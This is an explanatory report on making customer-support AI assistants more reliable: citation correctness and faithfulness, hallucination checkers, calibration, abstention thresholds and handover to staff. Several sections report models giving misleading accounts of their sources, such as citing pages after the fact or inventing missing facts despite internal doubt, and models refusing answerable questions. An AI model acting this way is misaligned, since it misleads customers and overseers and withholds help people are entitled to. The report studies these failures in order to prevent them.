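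Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany, and it writes "Berlin" from memory. If it then cites a passage that begins "The capital of Germany is Berlin", the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it cites a passage about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" occurs there, the citation is both unfaithful and incorrect. The researchers call finding a source afterwards post-rationalisation. Some systems do this by design, writing the answer first and then searching for support.

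It matters whether an assistant reads a rule from the page it cites or recalls it from memory when the rule changes, though a customer might reasonably not care as long as the page confirms the answer. If a shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, an assistant that reads the page will start answering "14 days", while one that relies on memory may keep answering "30 days" and link to the page that now gives 14.

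### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall is the share of statements in an answer that their citations support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Suppose the customer with sealed headphones gets this reply on day 20:

| Statement | Cited page | Does it support the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| You can return your sealed headphones until day 30. | Returns | Yes |
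| Please bring your receipt or order number. | Returns; Receipts | Yes, both do |
| You can return them at any branch. | Branches | Yes |
| Your refund will arrive within five days. | Payment methods | No |

Three of the four statements have support, so recall is 0.75. Four of the five citations support their statements, so precision is 0.8. A company needs both figures because it can easily improve one at the expense of the other. Citing every retrieved page for every sentence tends to raise recall and lower precision, while citing sources only for the safest sentence does the reverse.

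Both measures count all statements equally, although the customer may rely on the refund date more than on anything else in the reply. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, someone asked how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, is in a coma. The model attached citations to the word "novel" and to the title, which was already in the question, but not to "three months", the fact the person wanted.

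Neither measure shows whether an answer is true. A reply of "Yes, you have 60 days" that links to the shop's expired holiday page scores 1.0 on both.

### Checking the draft before the customer sees it

To enforce citations, the software checks each draft before sending it. For example, a draft might read, "You can return your headphones within 30 days, and your refund will arrive in 1–2 weeks."

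The software first splits the draft into statements that make sense on their own. This draft has two, one about the return period and one about the refund. The software would have to rewrite a sentence such as "They must be unopened" as "Headphones must be unopened for a return", because "they" alone does not identify what the rule applies to.

It then pairs each statement with a passage, either the one the model cited or the best match among the retrieved passages. Using the best match is more lenient, because a statement can pass even if the model cited the wrong page.

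Next, a checker tests whether the passage entails the statement, that is, whether the statement must be true if the passage is true. The returns page does not entail the first statement because the page covers only unopened goods, and no page entails the second.

Finally, the software corrects the draft. It can add "unopened" to the first statement and delete the second. If the remaining text no longer answers the question, as with the customer who has opened headphones, the assistant should decline to answer or involve an employee. Rewritten statements need another check because the model can make new mistakes when rewriting.

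Deleting a statement that fails the check can make a true reply false. If the draft reads "You can return headphones within 30 days. They must be unopened", and the checker wrongly rejects the second sentence, deleting it leaves a reply that implies opened headphones can be returned. When the software splits the text, it should therefore keep conditions and exceptions with the rule they limit.

Anaokar and colleagues tried two versions of this procedure in their consumer-law chatbot. The version that split each reply into claims, verified them and wrote a new reply averaged 0.59 hallucinations per reply, against 0.82 for the plain chatbot. A simpler version, in which the model criticised and edited the whole draft, averaged 0.45. But the split-and-verify version had fewer conversations with any hallucination, 15 out of 30 against 17 for the simpler version. The test was too small to show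 which version is better.

### How often the checkers are wrong, and what they cost

Anaokar and colleagues also tested three automatic checkers, the published HHEM 2.1 and LettuceDetect and their own HalluDetect, on 115 support conversations between the plain chatbot and legal experts. Human reviewers then judged what each checker had flagged and what it had missed. The last column below is calculated from the other two, and is approximate because the researchers averaged their rates over conversations.

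| Checker | Hallucinations caught, per 100 | Share of flags that were right | False alarms while catching them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 98 | 28% | about 250 |
| LettuceDetect | 97 | 31% | about 220 |
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini | 94 | 54% | about 80 |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 55% | about 70 |

The published checkers caught nearly every hallucination but also flagged polite phrases, questions to the customer and common-sense remarks. HalluDetect reduces these false alarms by scoring each suspected hallucination from 1 to 5 for severity and dropping those below 4. It still makes mistakes, such as flagging an email address as invented because no legal document contained it, although the user had supplied it earlier in the chat. A shop's checker would need to see the conversation as well as the passages, or it would flag the customer's own order number.

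Nearly half of the flags raised by even the best of these checkers are wrong, so automatic deletion would damage many sound replies. It makes more sense to rewrite flagged text and check it again, and to delete only details the customer can do without.

The extra work also takes time. The plain chatbot made two model calls per reply, the editing version three and the split-and-verify version four. Anaokar and colleagues report model calls and text volume, not seconds, but if each call took two seconds and the calls ran one after another, the customer would wait four, six or eight seconds. HalluDetect processes about 2.5 times as much text as the chatbot. Software can shorten the wait by checking separate statements at the same time, but it cannot show the reply word by word as the model writes it, because the customer would read sentences that had not passed the check.

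### How often cited answers fail the check

For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people judge the citations of four AI search engines. On average, 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision), with the engines ranging from 63.6 to 89.5 percent. Only about half of the sentences were fully supported by their citations (citation recall), though the share was higher for Bing Chat (58.7 percent) and NeevaAI (67.6 percent).

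The best-known recent figures come from an analysis of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. The New York Times commissioned the analysis from Oumi, a startup that builds models for checking AI output. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the method. Oumi entered the SimpleQA questions into Google and recorded each overview with the text of the pages it linked to. GPT-5 judged whether the overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's own model judged whether the linked text supported each claim.

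Of 1,609 overviews written by Gemini 3, 91 percent contained the correct answer, but only 39 percent were correct and had support for every claim. The remaining 52 percent, or about 57 percent of the correct overviews, made at least one claim that a reader could not confirm from the linked text. Of the 4,876 claims in all the overviews, 67 percent had support. Because an overview makes three claims on average, a failure rate of one claim in three affects many overviews.

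The unsupported claim in this study is often a detail outside the answer itself. Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked but judged support on everything in the overview, so the 52 percent includes correct answers with an unsupported detail. The analysis also has a selection effect. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) reports 4,326 searches, but Oumi could assess support only where every link led to a specific piece of text that it could locate. It compared claims with that text, not the whole page, so a claim judged unsupported may have had support elsewhere on the page.

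Oumi also compared two generations of Google's model on the 158 questions for which it had usable overviews from both:

| Overview | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |
| Correct, with support for every claim | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |

The overviews became more accurate, but their sources supported them less well. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* presents the 37 and 56 percent figures as shares of the correct answers, but they are shares of all 158 overviews. Among correct answers alone, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42 to 60 percent.

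Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's own corrected version differ by no more than about three percentage points, which answers the first objection but not the second. Oumi also has a commercial interest in showing that AI answers need checking, and it checked its judge by hand on only a small sample, including 25 accurate overviews. Even so, the gap between 91 and 39 percent is far too wide for the errors found in that sample to explain. A shop's assistant works from a few hundred pages instead of the open web and may do much better, but the shop cannot infer that from the accuracy of the assistant's answers and has to check the citations separately.

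Many answers refer to a source without providing one. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 368,644 exchanges in which a user of a general chatbot replied to a checkable statement. Their software found wording that invoked research, experts or another outside authority in 31.9 percent of the chatbots' answers and a web address in 1.33 percent. After correcting for the software's false matches, they estimate about 16 appeals to authority for every web address. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved. In customer support, the equivalent is "according to our returns policy" with no link or quotation. A company can have its software reject such phrases unless a passage from the source accompanies them.

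### Whether the answer came from the cited source

Faithfulness is harder to test because a faithful and an unfaithful citation can look the same. To tell them apart, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for RAG, answer questions with citations. They then copied a few words from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into a different document and asked again. A model that had relied on the original document should have kept citing it.

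When the words were planted in a relevant document that one 2024 model had not cited before, the model cited that document 57 percent of the time. The figure was 55 percent for documents it had already cited for something else and 12 percent for random ones. The 57 percent describes how this one model reacted to planted text, though people sometimes quote it as the share of AI citations that are unfaithful.

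*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on smaller models and compared each result with the result without the planted words. In one example, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added four words of its answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. When the researchers planted text in relevant passages that the model had not cited, their main 7-billion-parameter model switched its citation for 9 to 15 percent of statements on questions from Wikipedia, and for 2.9 percent on questions from other web pages.

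Their comparison also showed that the method can produce high citation rates that the planted words did not cause. When the researchers planted words in a document that the answer already cited elsewhere, and counted any citation of it, they got rates of 79 to 90 percent. Without the planted words, the rate was 100 percent, because they had chosen documents that the answer already cited. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that a model told to answer from the passages might legitimately cite one that now contains its words. The planting test therefore shows that citations follow matching words, but it does not establish that the model ignored its sources.

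Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a test closer to a shop's situation in *Cited but Unused*. They replaced a date or another number throughout the retrieved passages, much as if the shop had changed its return period, and asked the question again. A model that repeated the old number had answered from memory instead of using the passages. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the statements came from memory. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of these statements still had a citation, although no passage contained the old number any longer.

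The rate depended on whether the model had already learned the number. For one 7-billion-parameter model, 13.2 percent of statements came from memory when it could produce the number without any passages, and 2.9 percent when it could not. The risk is therefore lower for a small shop, whose return period the model probably never learned, than for a large airline or bank whose old rules are all over the web. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model's answer gave the new number but also included the old one from memory and said the source seemed wrong. If a company has just changed a rule, its assistant could tell customers that the new one seems wrong.

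Abbas and colleagues then ran entailment checkers on these answers, and the checkers could not distinguish remembered statements from those based on the passages. The researchers attribute this to models picking citations that agree with what they have already written. This explains ordinary use well, where the model's memory and the cited page usually agree. It fits their own test less well, because the cited passages there contradicted the remembered statements on the number in question. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the checker gave remembered statements higher support scores on average than those based on the passages. A checker that misses a changed year may also miss the difference between 30 and 60 days.

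For numbers, simply flagging any that were missing from the cited passage would have worked better. This rule would have caught all 35 remembered statements from that model, because the test was designed so that none of them cited a passage containing the number. Of the 373 cited statements that did come from the passages, 96.5 percent cited one that contained the number, so the rule would have raised about 13 false alarms. A shop can add this rule to its entailment check for prices, dates and periods. The rule can't replace that check, because it would wrongly flag "two weeks" where the page has "14 days" and would miss a correct number attached to the wrong goods.

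### What readers do with citations

People rarely open the sources cited in an AI answer. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, using data the Pew Research Center first reported on that year. About 1 percent of visits to search pages with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in it. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of these visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without an overview.

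The 1 percent is a slight underestimate because the researchers counted only the first three links in each overview and collected the pages about ten days after the end of the month. Many of the searches were also about low-stakes matters. But people do not check much more when asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 students answers from nine AI systems and asked them to judge whether the answers were right. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, but they still hovered over only about 22 percent of those references and clicked about 12 percent.

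People trust an answer more when it has citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and gave them answers with zero, one or five citations. Some got relevant citations and others got random ones taken from earlier participants' questions. Participants trusted answers with random citations more than answers with none, but less than answers with relevant citations. Five citations earned no more trust than one.

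Participants checked citations in only 9.8 percent of the cited answers, and the researchers counted moving the mouse over a citation as a check. When participants checked a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 out of 10 on average, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. The extra trust seems to disappear when readers see that a source is irrelevant. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because people who check may have been more sceptical to begin with.

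In a larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults AI search answers with valid references, invalid references or no references. References increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and broken or invented references did so as much as valid ones. The effect was stronger among people with less education.

Votes from people comparing two answers are more mixed. *Search Arena* (2025) found that citations raised an answer's chance of winning almost equally whether they supported a claim or were irrelevant to it, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27. But *SciArena* (2025) found that people judging answers about scientific literature clearly preferred correctly attributed citations, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people marked answers down when the citations in the text did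 not match the reference list. Readers can evidently recognise bad citations when they know the material or can see the mismatch in front of them. A customer asking about a refund usually can't do either unless the reply quotes the rule.

### Does a citation make checking the customer's job?

A company could argue that a customer who relies on an answer without opening the link it supplied accepts the risk. This argument has some merit, because the customer knows how much depends on the answer, and looking at a page takes little effort compared with losing a refund. Some people do adjust their checking in this way. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey in which about a tenth of users said they trusted AI answers less when more depended on them.

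However, most customers will not discover a false answer by checking its citation. Suppose 1,000 customers get the same false answer with a link to a page that contradicts it. At the rate Chapekis and colleagues observed, about ten would open the page. At the rate in Ding and colleagues' experiment, about 100 would look at the citation in some way, and not all of them would notice the contradiction. Customers worried about their money may check more often than people searching the web, but the rate would have to be far higher for most of them to find the error. The company could prevent all 1,000 false replies by comparing the answer with the page once and catching the contradiction.

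Citations are supposed to let customers check an answer, but they may also discourage checking, because people trust an answer more when it has one. An unchecked link can therefore do more harm than no link. Air Canada's chatbot linked to a page that contradicted its answer, and in a Munich case the AI's source was irrelevant to its statement. If a citation fails the company's check, the company should remove the statement along with the link, because deleting only the link would leave the customer with the same false answer.

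When customers question an answer, they often do so by asking the assistant. In Biswas and Lin's data, users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 percent of the exchanges in which they replied to a checkable statement. This doesn't measure how many people verify what they read, but it suggests that asking "Are you sure?" is a common way to check. A support assistant should respond by searching again and quoting the rule, since a reassurance from the same model adds no evidence.

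How much a company can fairly expect of customers also depends on what the citation shows them. If the reply says opened headphones can be returned but quotes "unopened goods only" directly below, a careful reader has a real chance of noticing the conflict. That chance is small if the reply links to 20 pages of terms. If it links to the old holiday page, checking makes the customer more confident in the false answer.

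## Estimating confidence and deciding whether to answer or hand over

Checking passages and citations catches many false answers, but the checkers also make mistakes, so some doubt remains about most replies. A company therefore needs a usable estimate of how likely a reply is to be right and a threshold for sending it, based on how serious a mistake would be. It also has to decide what happens to questions whose replies fall below that threshold.

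### What a confidence figure has to do

Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated assistant is right on 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* compares this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70 percent of the days forecast to have a 70 percent chance of rain.

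Suppose the shop's staff label 1,000 of the assistant's answers as right or wrong and group them by the assistant's confidence:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 500 | 475 | 95% | 3 points |
| 90% | 200 | 160 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 15 points |
| 50% | 100 | 30 | 30% | 20 points |

This assistant is overconfident in every group. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group, is 8.5 percentage points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error. The shop can correct for the overconfidence by using the measured accuracy instead of the assistant's stated confidence, so it would treat a stated 90 percent as 80 percent.

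As well as good calibration, the shop needs discrimination, which means that wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. Overall, 77.5 percent of these answers are right, so an assistant that attached "77.5 percent" to every answer would have a calibration error of zero. But as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a constant figure gives right and wrong answers identical scores. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect method.

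The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with 90 percent confidence adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used this score to test 15 leading models on 200 questions. Two models beat the human tester, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its true odds of being right. Newer models were not always better calibrated, so a shop that switches to one should measure calibration again, even if accuracy has gone up.

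### Estimating whether an answer is wrong

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a probability. Software can multiply these probabilities to get the probability of the whole reply. If ten tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35, and for twenty such tokens it is 0.12, so a longer wording of the same answer looks less certain. Taking the geometric average corrects for length but can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If "60" has a probability of 0.4 in a ten-token sentence about returns, and the other nine tokens have 0.99, the average is still 0.90. Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording, because a model may split probability between "within 30 days" and "up to 30 days", which mean the same thing.

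The company can instead ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which stated confidence beat token probabilities. It also cites broader evaluations which found that models were systematically overconfident and that their stated confidence depended strongly on how the prompt asked for it. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the gap between stated confidence and accuracy varied by task and reached 60 to 78 percentage points. In the worst failures, the models reported high confidence even though they were rarely right and their token probabilities were spread over many options.

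*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn from text how people express confidence, but not how often those people are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal states contain a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy, but that the confidence they state has almost no relation to it. The researchers read out the internal estimate and adjusted the model's states until the stated confidence matched. This lowered the calibration error considerably, but a shop can do it only with a model whose internal states it can access.

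A method that takes more computation is to have the model answer the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it to detect errors that are arbitrary as well as wrong. For example, when a model was repeatedly asked the same question about what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one.

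The software samples the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each entails the other. It then calculates the semantic entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*

*HalluScan* (2026) describes a simple version in which *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*. If the shop's assistant answers a question about the return period ten times, and six answers mean 30 days, three mean 60 and one means 45, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give 2.30.

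Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question. It reached an average AUROC of 0.79, against about 0.69 for entropy based on token probabilities and 0.70 for a method in which the model judges its own answer. For a longer reply, the software first extracts each claim, then has a model write questions that the claim would answer, and measures disagreement among the answers.

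The result depends on how finely the software groups the answers. In one of the researchers' examples, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and reported doubt where there was none. A shop also faces the opposite risk. Software that groups "30 days" with "30 days if unopened" would miss the disagreement about whether the item must be unopened.

Developers can also train a detector. They label a set of answers as right or wrong, then train a small classifier to predict those labels from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains the classifier to predict semantic entropy instead, so the system doesn't have to sample ten answers for every customer. Trained detectors are limited by the past questions they learn from. Farquhar and colleagues found that theirs did worse when new questions came from a different set than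 the training questions, as happens when a shop launches a product or changes a policy.

Finally, the search scores how closely each passage matches the question. If even the best score is low, the documents may contain nothing relevant. A high score shows only that the subject matches, as with the expired holiday page.

### When the model is consistently wrong

If the search returns only the holiday page, the assistant may answer "60 days" ten times out of ten. Semantic entropy is then zero, and the token probabilities, stated confidence and search score will probably all be high. These methods measure how strongly the model favors an answer given its passages, and here the passage is wrong.

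Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method, semantic entropy, does not help with systematic errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested it on such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 extra answers to each science or trivia question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. Across four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is near or below chance (0.5). Token probabilities, self-ratings and trained detectors also did worse on self-consistent errors, though the trained detectors stayed well above chance.

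Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may therefore be ones that disagreement among a model's own answers cannot reveal. A second model can help when the fault lies in the first model's training. A larger model from another developer made self-consistent errors on only 9.6 percent of the questions where the first model had made them. But a second model would help little with the holiday page, because it would read the same expired offer.

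Retrieved passages can also make a model look more certain than it should. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, gave two small models questions with no passage, a relevant one or a deliberately irrelevant one. One of their measures roughly counts the distinct meanings among ten answers. For one model, it averaged 4.18 without a passage and 1.08 with either a relevant or an irrelevant one. In *URAG* (2026), by contrast, adding ten random documents to ten retrieved ones lowered both accuracy and certainty on two of three question sets. An irrelevant passage may make a model's answers more alike when it is the only material available, but reduce the model's accuracy and certainty when it appears alongside relevant ones.

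Soudani and colleagues improved their estimates by adjusting for whether the passage supported the answer. On one question set, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.64 to 0.72. Their approach assumes that the passages are true and that nothing else in the same material contradicts the answer. The shop's old page breaks that assumption, so the shop has to estimate separately how reliable its pages are. If 98 percent of replies match their page and an audit finds that 95 percent of the pages customers need are correct, then however certain the assistant appears, only about 93 percent of its replies will be right.

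### How sure is sure enough

Let *p* be the probability that a reply is right. A right answer is worth *b*, a wrong one costs *c*, and a handover to an employee costs *h*. Sending the reply is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and handing over is worth −*h*, so sending is better when:

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* > −*h*

*p* > (*c* − *h*)/(*b* + *c*)

Suppose a right answer is worth $5 and a handover has a net cost of $6, because it takes $11 of an employee's time and still gives the customer a right answer. If a wrong answer about returns costs the customer a $200 refund, the AI should answer only when its confidence is above 194/205, or about 95 percent. If a wrong answer about where to find the receipt wastes $10 worth of time, the threshold is 4/15, or about 27 percent. The benchmark scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose is the special case in which a right answer earns one point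 and declining earns zero.

The cost *c* has to include what the customer loses, because the result depends heavily on whose losses the company counts. If the assistant wrongly refuses a $200 return, the shop keeps the money, so a shop that counted only its own losses might set *c* close to zero. The formula would then give a threshold below zero, so the assistant should always answer, even if it is nearly certain to be wrong.

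A single threshold for all questions is a mistake, as the table of 1,000 labelled answers makes clear. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 questions on which an error costs $200 and 1,000 on which it costs $10, and the assistant is equally reliable on both:

| Policy | 1,000 costly questions | 1,000 cheap questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only the most confident group | −$5,625 | −$875 | −$6,500 |
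| Answer everything | −$41,125 | +$1,625 | −$39,500 |
| Use a separate threshold for each | −$5,625 | +$1,625 | −$4,000 |

With a single threshold, the best option here is to answer only the most confident group. This costs $2,500 more than using two thresholds and needlessly sends 500 customers with trivial questions to an employee. The shop can do better without knowing exact costs by sorting questions into a few types, such as refunds, cancellation deadlines and general information, and setting a cautious threshold for those where a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse.

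The company should apply the threshold in software instead of leaving the decision to the model. When Kalai and colleagues told four leading models the scoring rule, the models declined to answer more often as the credit for declining rose, but still not often enough.

### Answer rate and error rate

Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate. The labelled answers give the shop these choices:

| Groups answered | Answer rate | Wrong, among answered questions | Wrong, among all questions |
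|---|---|---|---|
| 98% confidence only | 50% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 90% and above | 70% | 9.3% | 6.5% |
| 70% and above | 90% | 17.2% | 15.5% |
| All | 100% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

A vendor can make an assistant look more accurate by having it answer fewer questions, so a buyer should ask for the answer rate and the error rate together. Recalibrating the scores would not improve any row of this table, because it relabels the groups without changing their order. Better discrimination would improve the results, and with perfect discrimination the same assistant could answer 77.5 percent of the questions without error.

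### What a conformal guarantee covers

The error rates in such a table are estimates from one sample. Statistical techniques called conformal methods turn a labelled sample into a threshold with a guaranteed average error rate. They work with any model, even if its scores are badly calibrated.

Suppose the shop wants the assistant to send a wrong answer to at most 2 percent of all questions. Its staff label the assistant's answers to *n* past questions, and the software finds the lowest threshold that satisfies:

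(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ 0.02

Here *k* is the number of wrong answers that the assistant would have sent at that threshold. With 999 past questions, *k* can be at most 19. The extra 1 allows for the worst case, in which the next customer also gets a wrong answer. That makes at most 20 wrong answers to 1,000 questions. If the next customer's question comes from the same source as the other 999, it is equally likely to be any one of the 1,000, so the risk of sending that customer a wrong answer is at most 2 percent.

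This guarantee limits wrong answers to 2 percent of all questions, including those the assistant hands over. If the assistant answers only half of the questions, up to 4 percent of its answers may be wrong. The limit is also an average across all subjects. Suppose 10 percent of questions concern returns, and the assistant sends wrong answers to 10 percent of those but only 1 percent of the rest. The overall rate is 1.9 percent, which meets the target, but customers asking about returns get wrong answers at five times the target rate. The shop can set a separate threshold for each subject, but each subject then needs its own set of at least 49 labelled questions to meet a 2 percent target, even if the assistant makes no mistakes on them.

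The guarantee also assumes that future questions resemble the labelled ones. More exactly, it assumes exchangeability, which means that the order of the questions carries no information. Customers' questions change all the time. If returns rise from 10 to 40 percent of questions after Christmas, the overall error rate in the same example rises from 1.9 to 4.6 percent, although the assistant is no worse on any subject. A new policy is more dangerous, because answers that the staff labelled as right may now be wrong. After either change, the shop should label new questions and hand over more of the affected ones until it has enough new labels. If the staff had used the expired holiday page to label the answers, the guarantee would cover only agreement with that page.

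### How well models decline in tests

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary fact. For example, one asks for a dog's dose of a drug prescribed by weight but doesn't give the dog's weight. The researchers counted a reply as abstention if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. Results ranged from near-perfect on questions about things nobody knows to almost zero on medical questions with missing details. Support questions often resemble the medical ones because customers leave out facts, such as whether they have opened the box.

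Model size made almost no difference to abstention, even between versions of Llama with 8 and 405 billion parameters. Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average than the models they were based on. Their reasoning often included doubts, but they still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution but don't state this in their answers.

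AbstentionBench tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and o1, and its automatic judge agreed with human labels only 88 percent of the time, so its exact figures are a poor guide to current products. Its finding about reasoning still matters to a company choosing a model, because a model can get better at solving problems while getting worse at declining to answer. An instruction describing when not to answer helped, with little increase in needless refusals.

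Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared an instruction of this kind with a separate gate. The gate blocks a reply according to a score:

*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3

*A* is the agreement among three sampled answers, *P* is how stable the answer remains when the software rephrases the question, and *C* is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the source text. The gate blocks the reply if *S* is above 0.55. Hintsanen tested three OpenAI models on 50 questions, ten of each kind. These are the failures for GPT-4o mini:

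| Questions (10 of each) | No control | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer missing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sources conflict | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Related text without the answer | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| User demands a confident answer | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The gate failed mainly when two sources contradicted each other. The model picked one and repeated it consistently, in words that appeared in the source, so the score stayed below the limit. A returns page that says 30 days and a help page that says 28 would cause the same failure.

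The instruction caught these conflicts, but it made GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o each refuse one of the ten answerable questions (10 percent). This shows that needless refusals happen, but with so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

Hintsanen concludes that the instruction and the gate work best together, but for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o the combination did no better than the instruction alone and needed about 22 model calls per question. The evidence for the gate comes from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a further test of 100 questions with no source text, that model declined only 62 when instructed to, while the gate stopped all 100. A company using a capable model would probably get more from a good instruction and a check for conflicting pages than from this gate.

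More precise control may be possible inside the model. The models in which Nguyen and colleagues found the signals for declining too weak also leaned, just before writing, towards declining 32 percent of the questions they could have answered. Making these models more cautious overall would worsen that problem.

The researchers traced the decision whether to answer to a median of about 5 percent of each model's components and trained a small network to read those components' activity. The network reduced needless refusals from 32 to 12.7 percent and raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points, to about 81 percent. The improvement was about 7 points on two sets of questions that were not used in training. Semantic entropy performed close to chance in the same tests, with average AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.60. One likely reason is that the task was to detect questions that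 had no answer, and a model can give the same unfounded answer to such a question every time. The trained network needs access to the model's internals, so it suits companies that run an open model themselves.

### What a good handover needs

A handover passes the conversation, with its history, to a human employee. Low confidence is one reason for it, but the assistant should also hand over when customers ask for a person, dispute an answer, seem distressed or want something that only staff can grant. The customer who was in hospital and missed the return deadline by a day needs an employee even if the assistant is certain of the rule, because she wants an exception to it.

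For the opened headphones, the employee needs the customer's question as she worded it, the purchase date, the fact that the box is open, the returns page that the search found and the reason for the handover (no page covers opened goods). With only a transcript, the employee has to work all this out again, and without one the customer has to start over. The assistant should keep these facts separate from any draft answer, because an employee in a hurry may otherwise approve a fluent draft without checking it.

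The question also has to reach someone with the knowledge and authority to settle it. Even LinkedIn's improved system sent nearly a third of such conversations to the wrong team. Each wrong transfer means another wait, which the shop should include in *h*.

While a customer waits for an employee to answer, she should know that her question is still open, who will answer it and by when. She also must not lose any rights by waiting. If she asks about a return on day 29 and an employee replies on day 32, the return period will have ended before she gets an answer. The shop can preserve her right to return the item by treating the date of her question as the date of her return request.

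Employees make mistakes too, like the one who told a customer about a 96-hour period that wasn't in any document. If employees get 2 percent of the $200 questions wrong, that adds $4 to the cost of a handover and lowers the threshold from about 95 to 93 percent. Once an employee has settled a question that the documents don't answer, the shop can add the rule to the returns page to avoid paying for the same handover again.

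### When no employee is available

Handing over a conversation assumes that an employee is free to take it. Many companies have nobody on duty at night, and even when employees are working, a cautious threshold can send them more questions than they can handle. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 questions a day and the assistant answers only the half it is most confident about. If ten employees can each handle 40 questions a day, they answer 400 of the remaining 500, and the backlog grows by 100 a day. Customers who were told that a person would help them may then wait for days.

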